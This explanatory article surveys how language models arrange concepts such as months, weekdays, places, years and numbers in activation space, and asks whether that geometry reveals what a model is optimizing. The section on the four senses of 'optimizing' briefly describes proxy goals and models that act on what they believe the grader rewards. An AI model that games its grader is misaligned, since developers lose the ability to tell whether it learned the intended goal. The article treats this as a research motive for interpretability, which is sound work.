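# What the geometry of a model's concepts can reveal about what the model is optimizing

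## What is the geometry of a concept, and what does it mean to say a model is optimizing something?

A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers called an *activation*. A list of *d* numbers can be treated as a point in a space of *d* dimensions. The distances, angles and shapes formed by the points for related inputs make up their *representational geometry*. These arrangements are often surprisingly tidy. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an overview published by the interpretability company Goodfire in May 2026, lists loops for weekdays and months, curves for the years of history and smooth surfaces for colours. Networks learn these shapes during training without anyone specifying them, which raises the question of whether someone could infer what a model is optimizing from its geometry alone. Both terms need defining first, because researchers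 measure geometry with several tools that show different things, and they use "optimizing" in at least four senses.

### Twelve names, twelve points

Take the twelve month names and Llama-2-7B, a language model that Meta released in 2023. The model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and starts by looking up an *embedding* for each one: a vector of 4,096 numbers that stays the same whatever the surrounding text. "March" gets the same embedding in "March 3rd" and in "March on Rome", and it falls to the layers to tell the two apart. Each layer has an attention module, which carries information from one token position to another, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at a single position. Both add their output to a running total, the *residual stream*. Leaving out some rescaling, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from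 the Inside*, write it as

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding and $h_\ell$ the activation after layer $\ell$. To get the geometry of the months at layer 10, a researcher runs the names through the model one at a time and saves $h_{10}$ at the last token of each. The result is a matrix with 12 rows and 4,096 columns, or twelve points. Layer 20 would give twelve other points, possibly in another arrangement, so a claim about the geometry of a concept needs a layer attached to it.

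The reason to keep all 4,096 columns, instead of looking for a "June neuron", is that the information is in the pattern across neurons, and a single column is an arbitrary slice of that pattern. Some neurons do respond to one recognisable thing, but Bau (2024) explains in *Geometry of Distributed Representations* that many have no clear meaning on their own. Barez and colleagues add that a single neuron often responds strongly to several unrelated concepts.

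### Plots, tables and probes

A natural first step with twelve points in 4,096 dimensions is to plot them in two or three. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Twelve points vary in at most eleven directions, even in a 4,096-dimensional space, and the first two or three may capture enough of the variation for a useful plot. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) shows the months lying on a circle in plots of this kind, made after filtering out unrelated parts of the activations.

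Pictures made from principal components can mislead. Principal components describe only flat spaces, so for points on a curved surface they return the larger flat space that contains the surface and miss the surface itself (Chung and Abbott, 2021, *Neural population geometry*). For example, a circle takes up two principal components, even though one number, the angle, is enough to locate a point on it. The directions of greatest variation may also have little to do with the concept of interest. When Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, collected activations for the names of places and events, the first several components mostly separated the names by type of entity.

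A table of pairwise similarities describes the points without their coordinates. To build one for the months, we subtract the average of the twelve points from each point, then take the dot product of every pair. If the months are spaced evenly on a circle of radius $r$, the entry for months $i$ and $j$ is $r^2\cos(30^\circ \times (i-j))$, which is about $0.87r^2$ for January and February, zero for January and April, and $-r^2$ for January and July. Rotating the points leaves every entry unchanged, so we can compare tables from two networks even though column 17 in one has no particular relation to column 17 in the other.

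Both methods show whatever happens to be there. A *linear probe* starts from a quantity the researcher already has in mind and looks for a weighted sum of the activations that predicts it. For the months, the target could be the cosine and sine of each month's angle on the calendar. Gurnee and Tegmark used the standard recipe, ridge regression. With the activations in a matrix $A$ (one row per example) and the target values in $Y$, the weights are

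$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_W \|Y - AW\|_2^2 + \lambda\|W\|_2^2 = (A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1}A^\top Y$$

The first term penalises prediction errors and the second penalises large weights. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Gurnee and Tegmark chose it by cross-validation, which means they left out an example, fitted the rest, and checked the prediction for the one left out.

Twelve examples are far too few for this purpose. A probe with 4,096 weights for each column of $Y$ can fit twelve points to almost any target, even shuffled months, so only its accuracy on examples left out of the fit is informative. Gurnee and Tegmark used 39,585 place names for their map of the world.

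A probe may score well even on fresh examples mainly because of what the probe itself has learned, rather than what the model represents. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the usual checks for this. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed fitting the same probe to random labels and subtracting that accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. They called the difference *selectivity*, and it tends to be higher for linear probes than for nonlinear ones. Other researchers fit the probe to a network with random weights and find that it can still decode a fair amount.

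Gurnee and Tegmark raise a subtler worry that matters for claims about shape. If a model had only a separate yes-or-no direction for each country, a probe could multiply each one by that country's coordinates, add the results, and produce a decent map. The map's shape would then come from the coordinates the researchers supplied, and the model itself would contain only a list of countries. To test for this, they fitted the probe with whole countries left out. Errors on those countries were higher but still well below chance level, and the probe placed them in roughly the right direction but not in the right place. They call this weak evidence that the model itself has spatial features, which seems fair.

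### Comparing two networks

Often the question is whether two networks arrange the same inputs in the same way. The most common measure is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for this purpose. If $X$ and $Y$ hold the centred activations of two networks on the same inputs, the linear version is

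$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The formula looks opaque, but it compares two similarity tables. Write each network's table out as one long list of numbers, and CKA is the cosine of the angle between the lists, a reading that *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) also gives. It runs from 0 to 1, and it reaches 1 when one table is a multiple of the other. The networks can have different widths, since only the tables have to match in size.

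CKA ignores rotations and uniform scaling but registers stretching in one direction. A network's next layer could undo that stretching, or any other invertible linear change, which is a reason to ignore all such changes when comparing networks. However, Kornblith and colleagues proved that a score that does so cannot distinguish between representations with at least as many independent dimensions as there are examples. With twelve months and thousands of columns, nearly any two networks would look identical under such a score. The same researchers also found that networks with different random starting weights develop similar large principal components, so the relative size of directions carries information worth keeping.

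### Readable but unused

None of these tools shows that the model uses the structure they find. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) illustrates this with models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The training data contained only pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense could not help with the answer. After training, a small nonlinear probe could still tell past from present with 78 to 83% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. For models trained on an equal amount of ordinary data, the probe's accuracy was 80 to 83%.

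The tense information came largely from the word embeddings, which the models had inherited from an earlier training run on other text. In a companion experiment on the full dataset, starting with random embeddings lowered the probe's accuracy from 75–84% to 60–63%. Anyone who took the fact that a probe could read tense as a clue to the models' training task would therefore have been wrong, because the tense information was mostly left over from a different task. The same mistake is easy to make with large language models, because they typically go through several stages of training.

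Finding out whether a model uses a structure requires an *intervention*, which means changing the activation while the model runs and checking whether the output changes as predicted. Barez and colleagues describe the main ways of doing this. A researcher can remove a probe's direction $w$ from an activation $h$ by computing $\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\|w\|^2}w$, which leaves nothing along $w$. *Steering* adds a vector, $\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. *Patching* copies part of an activation from one run into another. If the model is completing "two months after April is" and a researcher swaps in the month component from "two months after January is", the answer should change from June to March if the model uses that component.

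A probe can work even when its direction is a poor guide to what drives the model's answers. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) took an existing, working truth probe for Google's Gemma-2-9B and broke the model's activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds each activation from a few components at a time. They ranked the features by alignment with the probe and, separately, by importance to the model. The rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Deleting features that the probe and the model shared flipped the output up to 27% of the time, compared with 6% for equally large sets that only the probe relied on and 1% for random sets.

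Interventions can also mislead. Deleting information may have no effect because the model holds a second copy elsewhere, and an intervention that does have an effect may have pushed the activation somewhere it never goes in normal use. Goodfire gives an example of the second problem using a simulated car in a valley. A network learned to predict the next video frame from the current state and a random push to the left or right, and its embeddings of the car's position formed a curved string. When the researchers moved an activation along the string, the predicted car rolled smoothly over the hills. When they moved it in a straight line between two points on the string, the predicted image became garbled or the car jumped to another spot. The intervention showed that the network used the string and that the curve was part of how it stored position.

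### Four senses of "optimizing"

In the plainest sense, a model is optimizing its *training objective*, the loss that training lowers or the reward that it raises. For a language model in its first stage of training, this is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The objective belongs to the training process, and the finished model need not contain any representation of it. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) stress in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that feedback can depend directly only on things the developers observe, which limits what they can put into the objective.

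To do well on an objective, a model usually has to infer something that isn't specified in the objective, which we call the *prediction target*. Suppose a source emits tokens according to a hidden state that changes over time. The best forecast of the next token then depends on the *belief state*: the probabilities an ideal observer would assign to the hidden states after seeing the tokens so far. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) reports that networks trained only on next-token loss learn to mirror the geometry of these belief states closely enough for a linear regression to recover it. Similarly, the car model's loss was computed on pixels, but the model had to track position to lower it.

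A *pursued goal* is what a trained agent steers towards, in new situations as well as familiar ones. It may be the intended goal or a *proxy goal*, which agrees with the intended goal in training but can differ from it later. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), for example, a simulated mouse heads for the corner where the cheese always was during training. The proxy can also be the grading process itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that act on what they believe the grader rewards, whatever the developers intended. Friedl and colleagues formalize this problem by defining an agent as a map from every possible change in its environment to a policy. Training samples only a small part of that map. They prove that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on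 behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if every piece of feedback is correct.

Finally, a model has a *preference ordering* if its choices rank the options consistently. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) has the model choose between two options, A and B, by answering with a single token. It then measures the gap between the two answers' *logits*, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. This gap equals the logarithm of the odds of choosing A over B, so it measures both the strength and the direction of the preference. A preference ordering summarizes choices, and a model can have one without pursuing anything from moment to moment. The ordering can also arise without anyone intending it. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) finds that language models have strong and stable preferences over how to spend their time, many of which do not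 appear to come from deliberate training.

### Forward and inverse

The forward question is what geometry a network's activations will take, given its training data and objective. Goodfire's account of the months is a forward explanation. Months near each other on the calendar turn up in similar contexts, so a network trained to predict text has to capture that regularity, and a cyclic arrangement does so compactly. The objective matters as well as the data. In *The Information Geometry of Representation Formation* (2026), changing the task reorganised the local geometry even though the kind of images and the architecture stayed the same.

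The inverse question is what a model is optimizing, in any of the four senses, given the geometry of its concepts. An agent with the intended goal and an agent with a proxy goal can behave identically during training, so a developer cannot tell which one they have by watching its behavior there. If the two goals produced different geometries, the developer could use the activations to tell the agents apart before they acted differently.

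That "if" is a question of *identifiability*, or whether the evidence fits only one objective or several equally well. Finding a structure in a model does not show that the model uses it, and showing that the model uses it does not identify an objective. It is easy to show that the car model contains the structure and uses it. In the classic version of that simulation, the aim is to get the car to the top of the hill, but Goodfire trained the model on random driving instead. A network trained to reach the top would also need to represent the car's position, and could well have formed much the same string.

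## What shapes do places, dates, numbers and rankings take inside language models?

Unlike the car model, which kept track of little besides one car, a language model keeps track of thousands of things, and nobody has a full catalogue of the shapes it uses for them. Researchers have concentrated on places, dates, numbers and rankings, partly because the right layout for these is already known.

### Places and years

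In 2023, Gurnee and Tegmark probed Llama-2 at three sizes (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters). Besides their world map, they tested the locations of places in the United States and New York City, the death years of historical figures, the release dates of songs, films and books, and the dates of New York Times headlines. They scored each probe by its $R^2$ on names left out of the fit, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The 70B model scored 0.911 for the world, 0.864 for the United States, 0.885 for songs, films and books, 0.835 for historical figures and 0.746 for headlines. New York City scored lowest, at 0.359, as might be expected when most of its schools and bus stops are obscure. Model size made the most difference for New York, where the 7B model scored only 0.219, compared with 0.881 for the world. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network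 made little difference, so a weighted sum of the activations recovers nearly everything that the more flexible probe can find.

Gurnee and Tegmark tested whether a model uses the same directions for different types of entity, or has, for example, one "latitude" direction for cities and another for lakes, which the probe just adds together. They left out one type at a time when training the probe, then tested it on that type. They measured error as the share of names whose predictions land closer to the true spot than the right name's prediction does, so chance is 0.5. In the 70B model, the error on the world map rose from 0.113 to 0.147, which suggests that the directions are mostly shared. The error for songs, films and books rose more, from 0.159 to 0.271.

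The evidence that the probe isn't building its layout from a plain list is also stronger for the years than for the map. Leaving out whole countries more than doubled the error on the world map, from 0.071 to 0.164, while leaving out whole centuries of historical figures raised the error only from 0.115 to 0.119. A probe that relied on an unordered list of centuries could not place a century left out of its training.

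Gurnee and Tegmark ran a small but direct test of whether a model uses its representation of time. In the 7B model, they found a single neuron that follows release dates and held it at a series of fixed values while the model completed sentences of the form "... was written in 19". The predicted decade changed for the song, the film and the book they tried.

The test for location came a few months later, in *More than Correlation* (Chen, Gan and colleagues, 2023). The researchers had GPT-Neo, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, complete sentences saying which country a city is in. Partway through the model, they shifted the city's activation so that a probe read its coordinates as either closer to the truth or further from it. Shifting it further away reduced accuracy to nearly zero, while shifting it closer raised accuracy by only 0.0018. They attributed the difference to the model already being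 about as accurate as it could get. That may be right, but there is no limit to how far the coordinates can be moved from the truth, and eighty steps in that direction could have pushed the activation well outside its normal range, where much of the model's processing would fail.

A more telling experiment shifted the model's representation of Tokyo's location towards Buenos Aires. A classifier reading the model's last layer then scored Argentina and Brazil higher and Japan, China and South Korea lower, but the classifier's answer was still Japan. Location seems to influence the answer without deciding it, presumably because the model also stores the fact that Tokyo is in Japan.

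### Weekdays and months

A probe finds the structure its user was looking for. Engels and colleagues avoided much of this problem when they found their circles. They looked for features that need two dimensions and can't be split into simpler ones. Their definition excludes pairs of numbers that vary independently and pairs that are never active together. A circle qualifies because a point's horizontal position leaves only two options for its vertical position.

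To search for such features, the researchers took the components that sparse autoencoders had learned, grouped those that pointed in similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and inspected the results. Out of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, one held the weekdays, one the months and one the years of the twentieth century, each in order around a circle. All three ranked in the top 30 on a score meant to identify features that cannot be split. The weekdays and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B. The researchers had not given the autoencoders the calendar order, but they did choose the pair of principal components that showed each circle best. This was usually the second and third, because the first tracked how strongly the group responded.

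They then asked the models questions such as what day is two days from Monday. Llama 3 8B got 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions right, and Mistral got 31 and 125. GPT-2 got 8 and 10, about what guessing would give. So GPT-2 arranges weekdays and months in tidy circles but can't do calendar arithmetic with them.

In the two larger models, the circle affects the answer. Engels and colleagues fitted a plane in which the starting days lay on a circle, moved the activation to another day's position in that plane, and replaced everything outside the plane with its average over all the prompts. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole layer from a prompt about the other day. The section on calculation covers how a model gets from the starting day to the answer.

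### Numbers

Models seem to store a number $n$ more as a set of waves than as a point on a line. These waves, called *Fourier features*, are sines and cosines of $n$, each with its own period. A wave with period 10 gives the last digit, and a wave with a very long period gives a rough size. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, compared the number embeddings of eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. They ranked the frequencies in each model by strength, and the top 63 were the same in all eight. They chose 63 because it was the highest cut-off with perfect agreement, which makes the result look a little stronger than it is, but other word pieces that the models share showed nothing similar.

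They also built a probe that assumes this kind of code. From an activation $x$, it gives each candidate value $n$ between 0 and 999 the score

$$\mathrm{score}(n) = \sum_j a_j \sin(\phi_j + f_j n)\,(Wx)_j$$

and picks the highest. Fitting sets the weights $W$ and the strength $a_j$, shift $\phi_j$ and frequency $f_j$ of each wave. Tested on numbers missing from the fit, in ordinary sentences about things like cooking and medicine, the probe was right more than 90% of the time at most layers of six models. Outside the first and last layers, a probe fitted at one layer of Llama 3.2 1B generally worked at the others.

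When a model was about to get a multiplication or division wrong, Štefánik and colleagues shifted its activation towards the wave code for the right answer. At the best layer and strength, this corrected up to 30% of the multiplication errors and 42% of the division errors. The result suggests that later layers use the code, but it can't show that the model knew the answer, because the researchers supplied it.

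When the task changes, a model's representations of numbers keep their arrangement relative to one another but move to a different part of the model's internal space. In *The Representational Geometry of Number*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) put the numbers 1 to 9 into sentences about quantities, comparisons, sums, odd and even numbers, and other topics. They then shifted, rotated and rescaled the nine points representing the numbers in one task to fit the nine points from another as closely as possible. The average mismatch was about 0.010, against 0.077 to 0.273 when they shuffled which number was which. But in Qwen2.5-Math, the main directions of variation for one task usually captured less than 20% of the variation in another. This difference between tasks may partly explain why the wave probes that Štefánik and colleagues fitted on arithmetic prompts transferred poorly to ordinary text.

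Hu and colleagues found similar arrangements in BERT, which learned by filling in masked words, and GPT-2, which learned by predicting the next word. So it is hard to infer from the layout of small numbers which of the two objectives a model was trained on. The layout also reflects properties other than size. In Qwen2.5-Math, the direction separating odd from even numbers is at 88.8° to the direction of increasing size, so the two hardly interfere. The direction for prime numbers is at only 68.8°, which makes sense because primes become rarer as numbers grow.

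Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for a simple curve of magnitude and didn't find one. They grouped numbers from web text by order of magnitude and averaged the activations in each group, using two Gemma-2 models and Qwen3-4B. A linear probe could predict the order of magnitude moderately well, with a best $R^2$ between 0.54 and 0.69, but the averages needed four or five principal components and didn't fall in order along them. This may still be consistent with the wave code, because a group such as 100 to 999 includes numbers from all around every fast wave, so averaging them removes most of the code.

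Bracket depth in computer code (how many brackets are open at a given point) looked much cleaner, with over 90% of the variation between averages on one component. But a single outlier can produce a percentage that high, and in Gemma-2-2B, depth 0 points in its own direction while depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical. Bassi and Tomar also point out that averages can trace a neat curve even if the individual tokens lie far from it.

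### Rankings

A pure ranking forms a line, at least in a toy model. In *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, Singh (2026) trained one-layer networks on a hidden order of 10 to 20 items, showing them only neighbouring pairs (A comes before B, B before C), then tested them on pairs further apart. As the networks learned to order the distant pairs, the items' embeddings lined up by rank, with a correlation of 0.96 for 15 items. The networks were also more confident when comparing items further apart, as people and animals are. Singh's measurements come from the best moment in training, and with more training both the line and the accuracy on distant pairs got worse.

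Singh then looked for similar lines in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a full language model. The digits' positions along the second principal component correlated with their numerical order at about 0.81. For months, the correlation with calendar order was only 0.41, which Singh interprets as a sign that they form a circle, since a straight line captures a circle poorly. That's plausible, but twelve months in random order would also score about 0.41, on average, along the best of three components. The digits scored well above that level, but there are only ten of them, and Singh didn't intervene on the model to test whether it uses their order.

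### Dates in a question

If lines, circles and clusters are all on offer, it makes sense to test them against one another. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, do this by writing each candidate shape as a table of distances. For a circle, with dates running from 0 on 1 January to 1 on 31 December, the distance between dates $y_i$ and $y_j$ is

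$$d(y_i,y_j) = 2\sin\big(\pi\min(\delta, 1-\delta)\big), \qquad \delta = |y_i-y_j|$$

For a line it is just $\delta$, and for clusters it is 0 within a group and 1 between groups. The method looks for the linear projection $W$ of the activations that best reproduces the table, and then measures the mismatch on examples left out of the fit:

$$S = \frac{\sum_{i<j}\big(\|Wx_i - Wx_j\| - d(y_i,y_j)\big)^2}{\sum_{i<j} d(y_i,y_j)^2}$$

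The shape with the lowest $S$ wins. Each prompt described three people and ended with a cue for one of their names, so guessing is right about a third of the time. These are the results for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, where a higher $-\log S$ means a better fit:

| What the prompt asks | Best shape | $-\log S$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who did something first, by date | Circle | 2.50 | 81% |
| Who was born in a given season | Clusters | 7.03 | 74% |
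| Who is oldest, given events on their birthdays | Semicircle | 2.19 | 49% |
| Who does a chore more often | Logarithmic line | 3.73 | 46% |
| Whose workshop ends first | Logarithmic line | 3.12 | 30% |
| Who did something last, by the clock | Circle | 1.28 | 30% |

The first two rows are the most relevant to inferring what a model is optimizing from its geometry. They use the same sentences about dates and differ only in the question. At the last token of the prompt, the dates form a circle when the question is who came first and separate clusters when it is about seasons. The shape at that token reflects what the model has to work out next, which is the prediction target for that prompt.

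A model can have a clean circle of dates and still answer questions about dates poorly. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct has a cleaner circle than Llama (3.27) but gets 36% of those questions right, which is close to guessing. Tiblias and colleagues found that better-formed shapes went with better answers, but only among models that beat chance.

They also tested whether Llama uses the two dimensions their method had found, by adding noise to the dates at its first layer. Noise in just those two dimensions lowered the accuracy, while noise in random subspaces of up to about 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. This shows that the model relies on the information in those two dimensions. Noise scrambles any arrangement equally well, so the test can't show whether the model needs a circle in particular.

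Several shapes often scored nearly the same, so Tiblias and colleagues used 500 rounds of resampling to choose a winner for each task. They warn that the logarithmic lines may partly come from the data, because they had spaced the time intervals logarithmically. They also tried the method on cities in the same Llama model, where a sphere scored better (2.29) than a flat map (1.93), so the flat maps from linear probes may be flattened globes.

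### Is the shape in the model or in the projection?

There are many ways to project thousands of dimensions down to two or three, so a method that searches for a projection showing a circle may find one even if the model doesn't arrange dates that way. Testing the projection on held-out dates helps less than it seems to, because a model could store the months as twelve unrelated items, as with the list of countries, and the projection could still put each month, along with any unseen dates in it, in the right place on the circle.

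The order of the weekdays can be checked without a projection. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, averaged the activations for each day and measured the distances between the averages in the full space. The shortest round trip through all seven averages followed calendar order. Seven points allow 360 round trips, so this is unlikely to be luck, and the order is in the model. It is much less clear what lies between the days in that space.

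One answer is that the ring is continuous and the model moves along it. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) argue for this in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, using layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B. They asked questions like "What day is four days after Monday?", averaged the activations for each answer, and drew a smooth curve through the averages. They drew a second curve through the model's output distributions (the probabilities it gives to each possible answer). Distances along the two curves had correlations of 0.99 for weekdays, 0.89 for months, and 0.999 for both letters and ages. Straight-line distances between the same activations had lower correlations, at 0.89 for weekdays, 0.53 for months, 0.71 for letters and 0.36 for ages.

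The near-perfect correlations are less impressive than they look, because the researchers drew both curves through the points in the known order. If the gaps between neighbours are roughly even, the distance along either curve is roughly proportional to the number of steps, so the two distances will correlate closely. Even randomly scattered points would give this result if they were joined in the same order on both curves.

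The steering experiments are better evidence. Wurgaft and colleagues moved the activation from one day to another in 50 steps. Along the curve, the probability passed smoothly from each day to the next, but along a straight line it jumped between days that aren't neighbours and sometimes went mostly to words that aren't days midway. Averaged over the four tasks, the outputs strayed about 2.8 times as far from the model's normal ones on the straight path as on the curve. The researchers also worked backwards from a path through the outputs, searching for activations that would produce it. For weekdays, the path they found followed the activation curve with an $R^2$ of 0.77, against 0.42 for a straight line.

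That shows the curve is a much better route than the straight line, but not that the points between Monday and Tuesday represent anything in the model. A curve drawn through Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday passes through them in that order whether the days form a ring or are seven separate points.

Gupta and colleagues argue that the weekdays are separate dots. They used the same kind of curve in the same model but changed the activation at layer 2, so that the later layers could process the change. The response came in steps, hardly changing near a weekday and changing quickly between weekdays. At layer 28 they got a smoother response, as Wurgaft and colleagues had. The model has 32 layers, so an activation at layer 28 is already close to an answer, and a point halfway between two days gives roughly half the probability to each. The smooth curve there may show little more than the output probabilities.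 The steps aren't conclusive either, since Gupta and colleagues concede that it isn't settled whether low sensitivity reliably marks the activations a model normally produces.

If the gaps between days on the ring mean something, some inputs should produce activations that fall in them. Time of day is the obvious candidate. Engels and colleagues had reported that "very early on Tuesday" sits slightly towards Monday and "very late" slightly towards Wednesday. Gupta and colleagues saw this shift too, but with clock times it was at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases like "very rainy" caused shifts of about the same size. When they pushed the activation halfway to the next day and had the model predict an hour, as in "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", the prediction moved by less than 0.02 hours. A push of the same size along a direction outside the ring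 moved it by one to two hours, so the model does represent the time of day, but not on the ring.

When a sentence leaves the model uncertain between two days, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation stays near one day's spoke and moves towards the centre as the odds get more even, so these sentences don't fill the gaps between the spokes either.

In ordinary text, the gaps between weekdays on the ring look filled mostly because the context shifts the whole ring sideways. Gupta and colleagues plotted the activations for tens of thousands of short web excerpts ending in a weekday. Activations for the same day scattered by 0.65 of the ring's radius, and neighbouring days were only 0.90 of the radius apart. The surrounding text could have caused this scatter by moving a day around the ring or by shifting the whole ring. To separate the two effects, the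 researchers swapped the last word of each excerpt for each of the other six days and subtracted the average activation of the seven versions. The scatter fell to 0.23, leaving seven distinct clusters.

The evidence suggests that models represent the days of the week as seven ordered points rather than a continuous ring. This may not hold for other concepts, since there are only seven days to represent. Colours and positions vary continuously, and a model may well use every point on its curves for them.

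## Can the geometry be predicted from the data and the training loss?

Researchers can predict the circle in which a language model arranges the months by counting words in a large body of text, without using a neural network. For small artificial languages, they can predict a fractal from the rules that generate the text, and small transformers trained on that text contain it. Both predictions go from data to geometry. How much they help in inferring the training objective from the geometry depends on how many objectives produce the same shape.

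### Counting words that appear together

Word-embedding models such as word2vec are about the simplest language models there are. They give each word one vector and learn only from which words appear near each other. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found the same circles and curves in these models as in large ones, and derived them mathematically. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability of finding words $i$ and $j$ in the same short stretch of text, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ the frequencies of the two words. If words fell independently of one another, $P_{ij}$ would equal $P_iP_j$. The theory works with the excess over that rate:

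$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\frac{1}{2}(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)} \approx \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}$$

A pair that co-occurs at the chance rate scores 0. A pair that co-occurs at twice that rate scores 0.67, close to log 2 (0.69).

Training a word-embedding model approximately amounts to choosing vectors whose dot products reproduce $M$ as closely as the number of dimensions allows. The best choice uses the *eigenvectors* of $M$. Each eigenvector assigns one number to each word, and multiplying it by $M$ only rescales it, by a factor called its *eigenvalue*. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue becomes the first principal component of the embeddings, the one with the next largest becomes the second, and so on, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue.

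Suppose the excess for two months depends only on the gap between them, so that January and February have about the same excess as November and December. Each row of the twelve-by-twelve table for the months is then the row above shifted one place. Multiplying a wave around the calendar by this table replaces each month's value with a weighted sum of all the values, where the weights depend only on the gap between months. A sine or cosine wave keeps its shape and only gets taller or shorter, so these waves are the eigenvectors whatever the weights are. A sine and a cosine with the same number of cycles have equal eigenvalues, and plotting one against the other gives a circle.

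The weights decide how large each wave is. In Wikipedia, the excess falls off roughly exponentially with the gap. Karkada and colleagues put the year on a line from −1 to 1 with its ends joined, so that a month is a step of 1/6, and let the excess at distance $\Delta$ fall as $e^{-\Delta/\sigma}$, with smaller terms for going around the year again. The wave with $n$ cycles a year then has squared amplitude

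$$a_n^2 = \frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2\pi^2n^2}$$

When $\sigma = 0.5$, the excess drops to 37% after three months. The squared amplitudes are $1/(1+2.47) \approx 0.29$ for waves with one cycle a year, $1/(1+9.87) \approx 0.09$ for two and $1/(1+22.2) \approx 0.04$ for three. The formula is exact only for many closely spaced dates, but with twelve months the circle formed by the one-cycle waves still accounts for more than half of the variation, so it dominates any two-dimensional plot. The wave with two cycles a year raises opposite months, such as January and July, and lowers the months halfway between them. Adding it as a third dimension bends the circle into a saddle, which researchers call a Pringle after the crisp.

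Years don't wrap around, so the waves no longer complete a whole number of cycles. The two slowest waves trace an open loop, and the faster ones add the ripples that other researchers had noticed in large models. On Wikipedia, the curve for the years 1700 to 2020 follows the prediction except for kinks at the two world wars. The theory should fail there, because so many articles discuss those years that the gap between two dates no longer determines how often they co-occur.

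The same mathematics explains why linear probes recover years and map coordinates so easily. A weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line, as in a Fourier series, and each extra wave improves the fit. Karkada and colleagues prove that with $r$ principal components, the squared error falls at least as fast as about $1/r$ for years and $1/\sqrt{r}$ for places on a map. The probes that Gurnee and Tegmark fitted to Llama-2 could therefore have worked on a model that had learned little more than co-occurrence counts.

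The researchers tested the theory by comparing its predictions with word vectors from 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia and with activations from the language model Gemma 2 2B. The curves for months and years look alike in all three. For the US states, which are unevenly spaced, they had to find the waves numerically, and the match is looser. The theory correctly predicts the relative sizes of the waves but usually not their overall scale. It also doesn't account for context. In the word vectors, "May" sits away from the other months because it is also a verb. The same happens in Gemma when the word appears alone, but when the prompt begins "The month of the year is", "May" moves back towards its place as the activation passes through the layers.

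### Months that never meet

The months still form a circle when the data on how often they appear near one another is removed. Karkada and colleagues describe their test as removing every sentence in which two months co-occur, but they actually edited the table. They set every month–month entry of $M$ to zero, the chance level, and recomputed the embeddings with 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words. With May left out, the months still formed a circle in the right order, and the dot products between them closely matched the erased entries. Editing the table removes somewhat less information than deleting the sentences would, because a sentence that mentions December and January may also mention snow, and the edited table keeps those counts.

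The circle survives because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" appears more often with December than with August, and "beach" does the opposite. If the embeddings had as many dimensions as there are words, they could reproduce the erased entries as zeros. With only 1,000 dimensions, they can capture only the strongest patterns in the whole vocabulary. The eigenvalue of the seasonal pattern grows with the number of seasonal words, while the edit changes only 144 entries. When the researchers tested this on a tiny vocabulary, the twelve months and ten seasonal words were enough to recover the circle, but the months and the number words "one" to "seventeen" were not.

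So a shape may come from text that never mentions any two of its points together. That makes the theory more believable for large models, which also have far fewer dimensions than words, but makes the shape harder to trace to a particular part of the training data.

### Chords and stars

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the argument from one symmetry, moving every month along by one, to any set of moves that leaves the co-occurrence table unchanged, including reflections and rotations in three dimensions. The paper first repeats the months analysis on a much smaller sample of Wikipedia (17 million words). The average excess for each gap predicted the individual pairs with an $R^2$ of 0.87. The predicted positions of the months had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the real ones, compared with 0.35 for shuffled labels.

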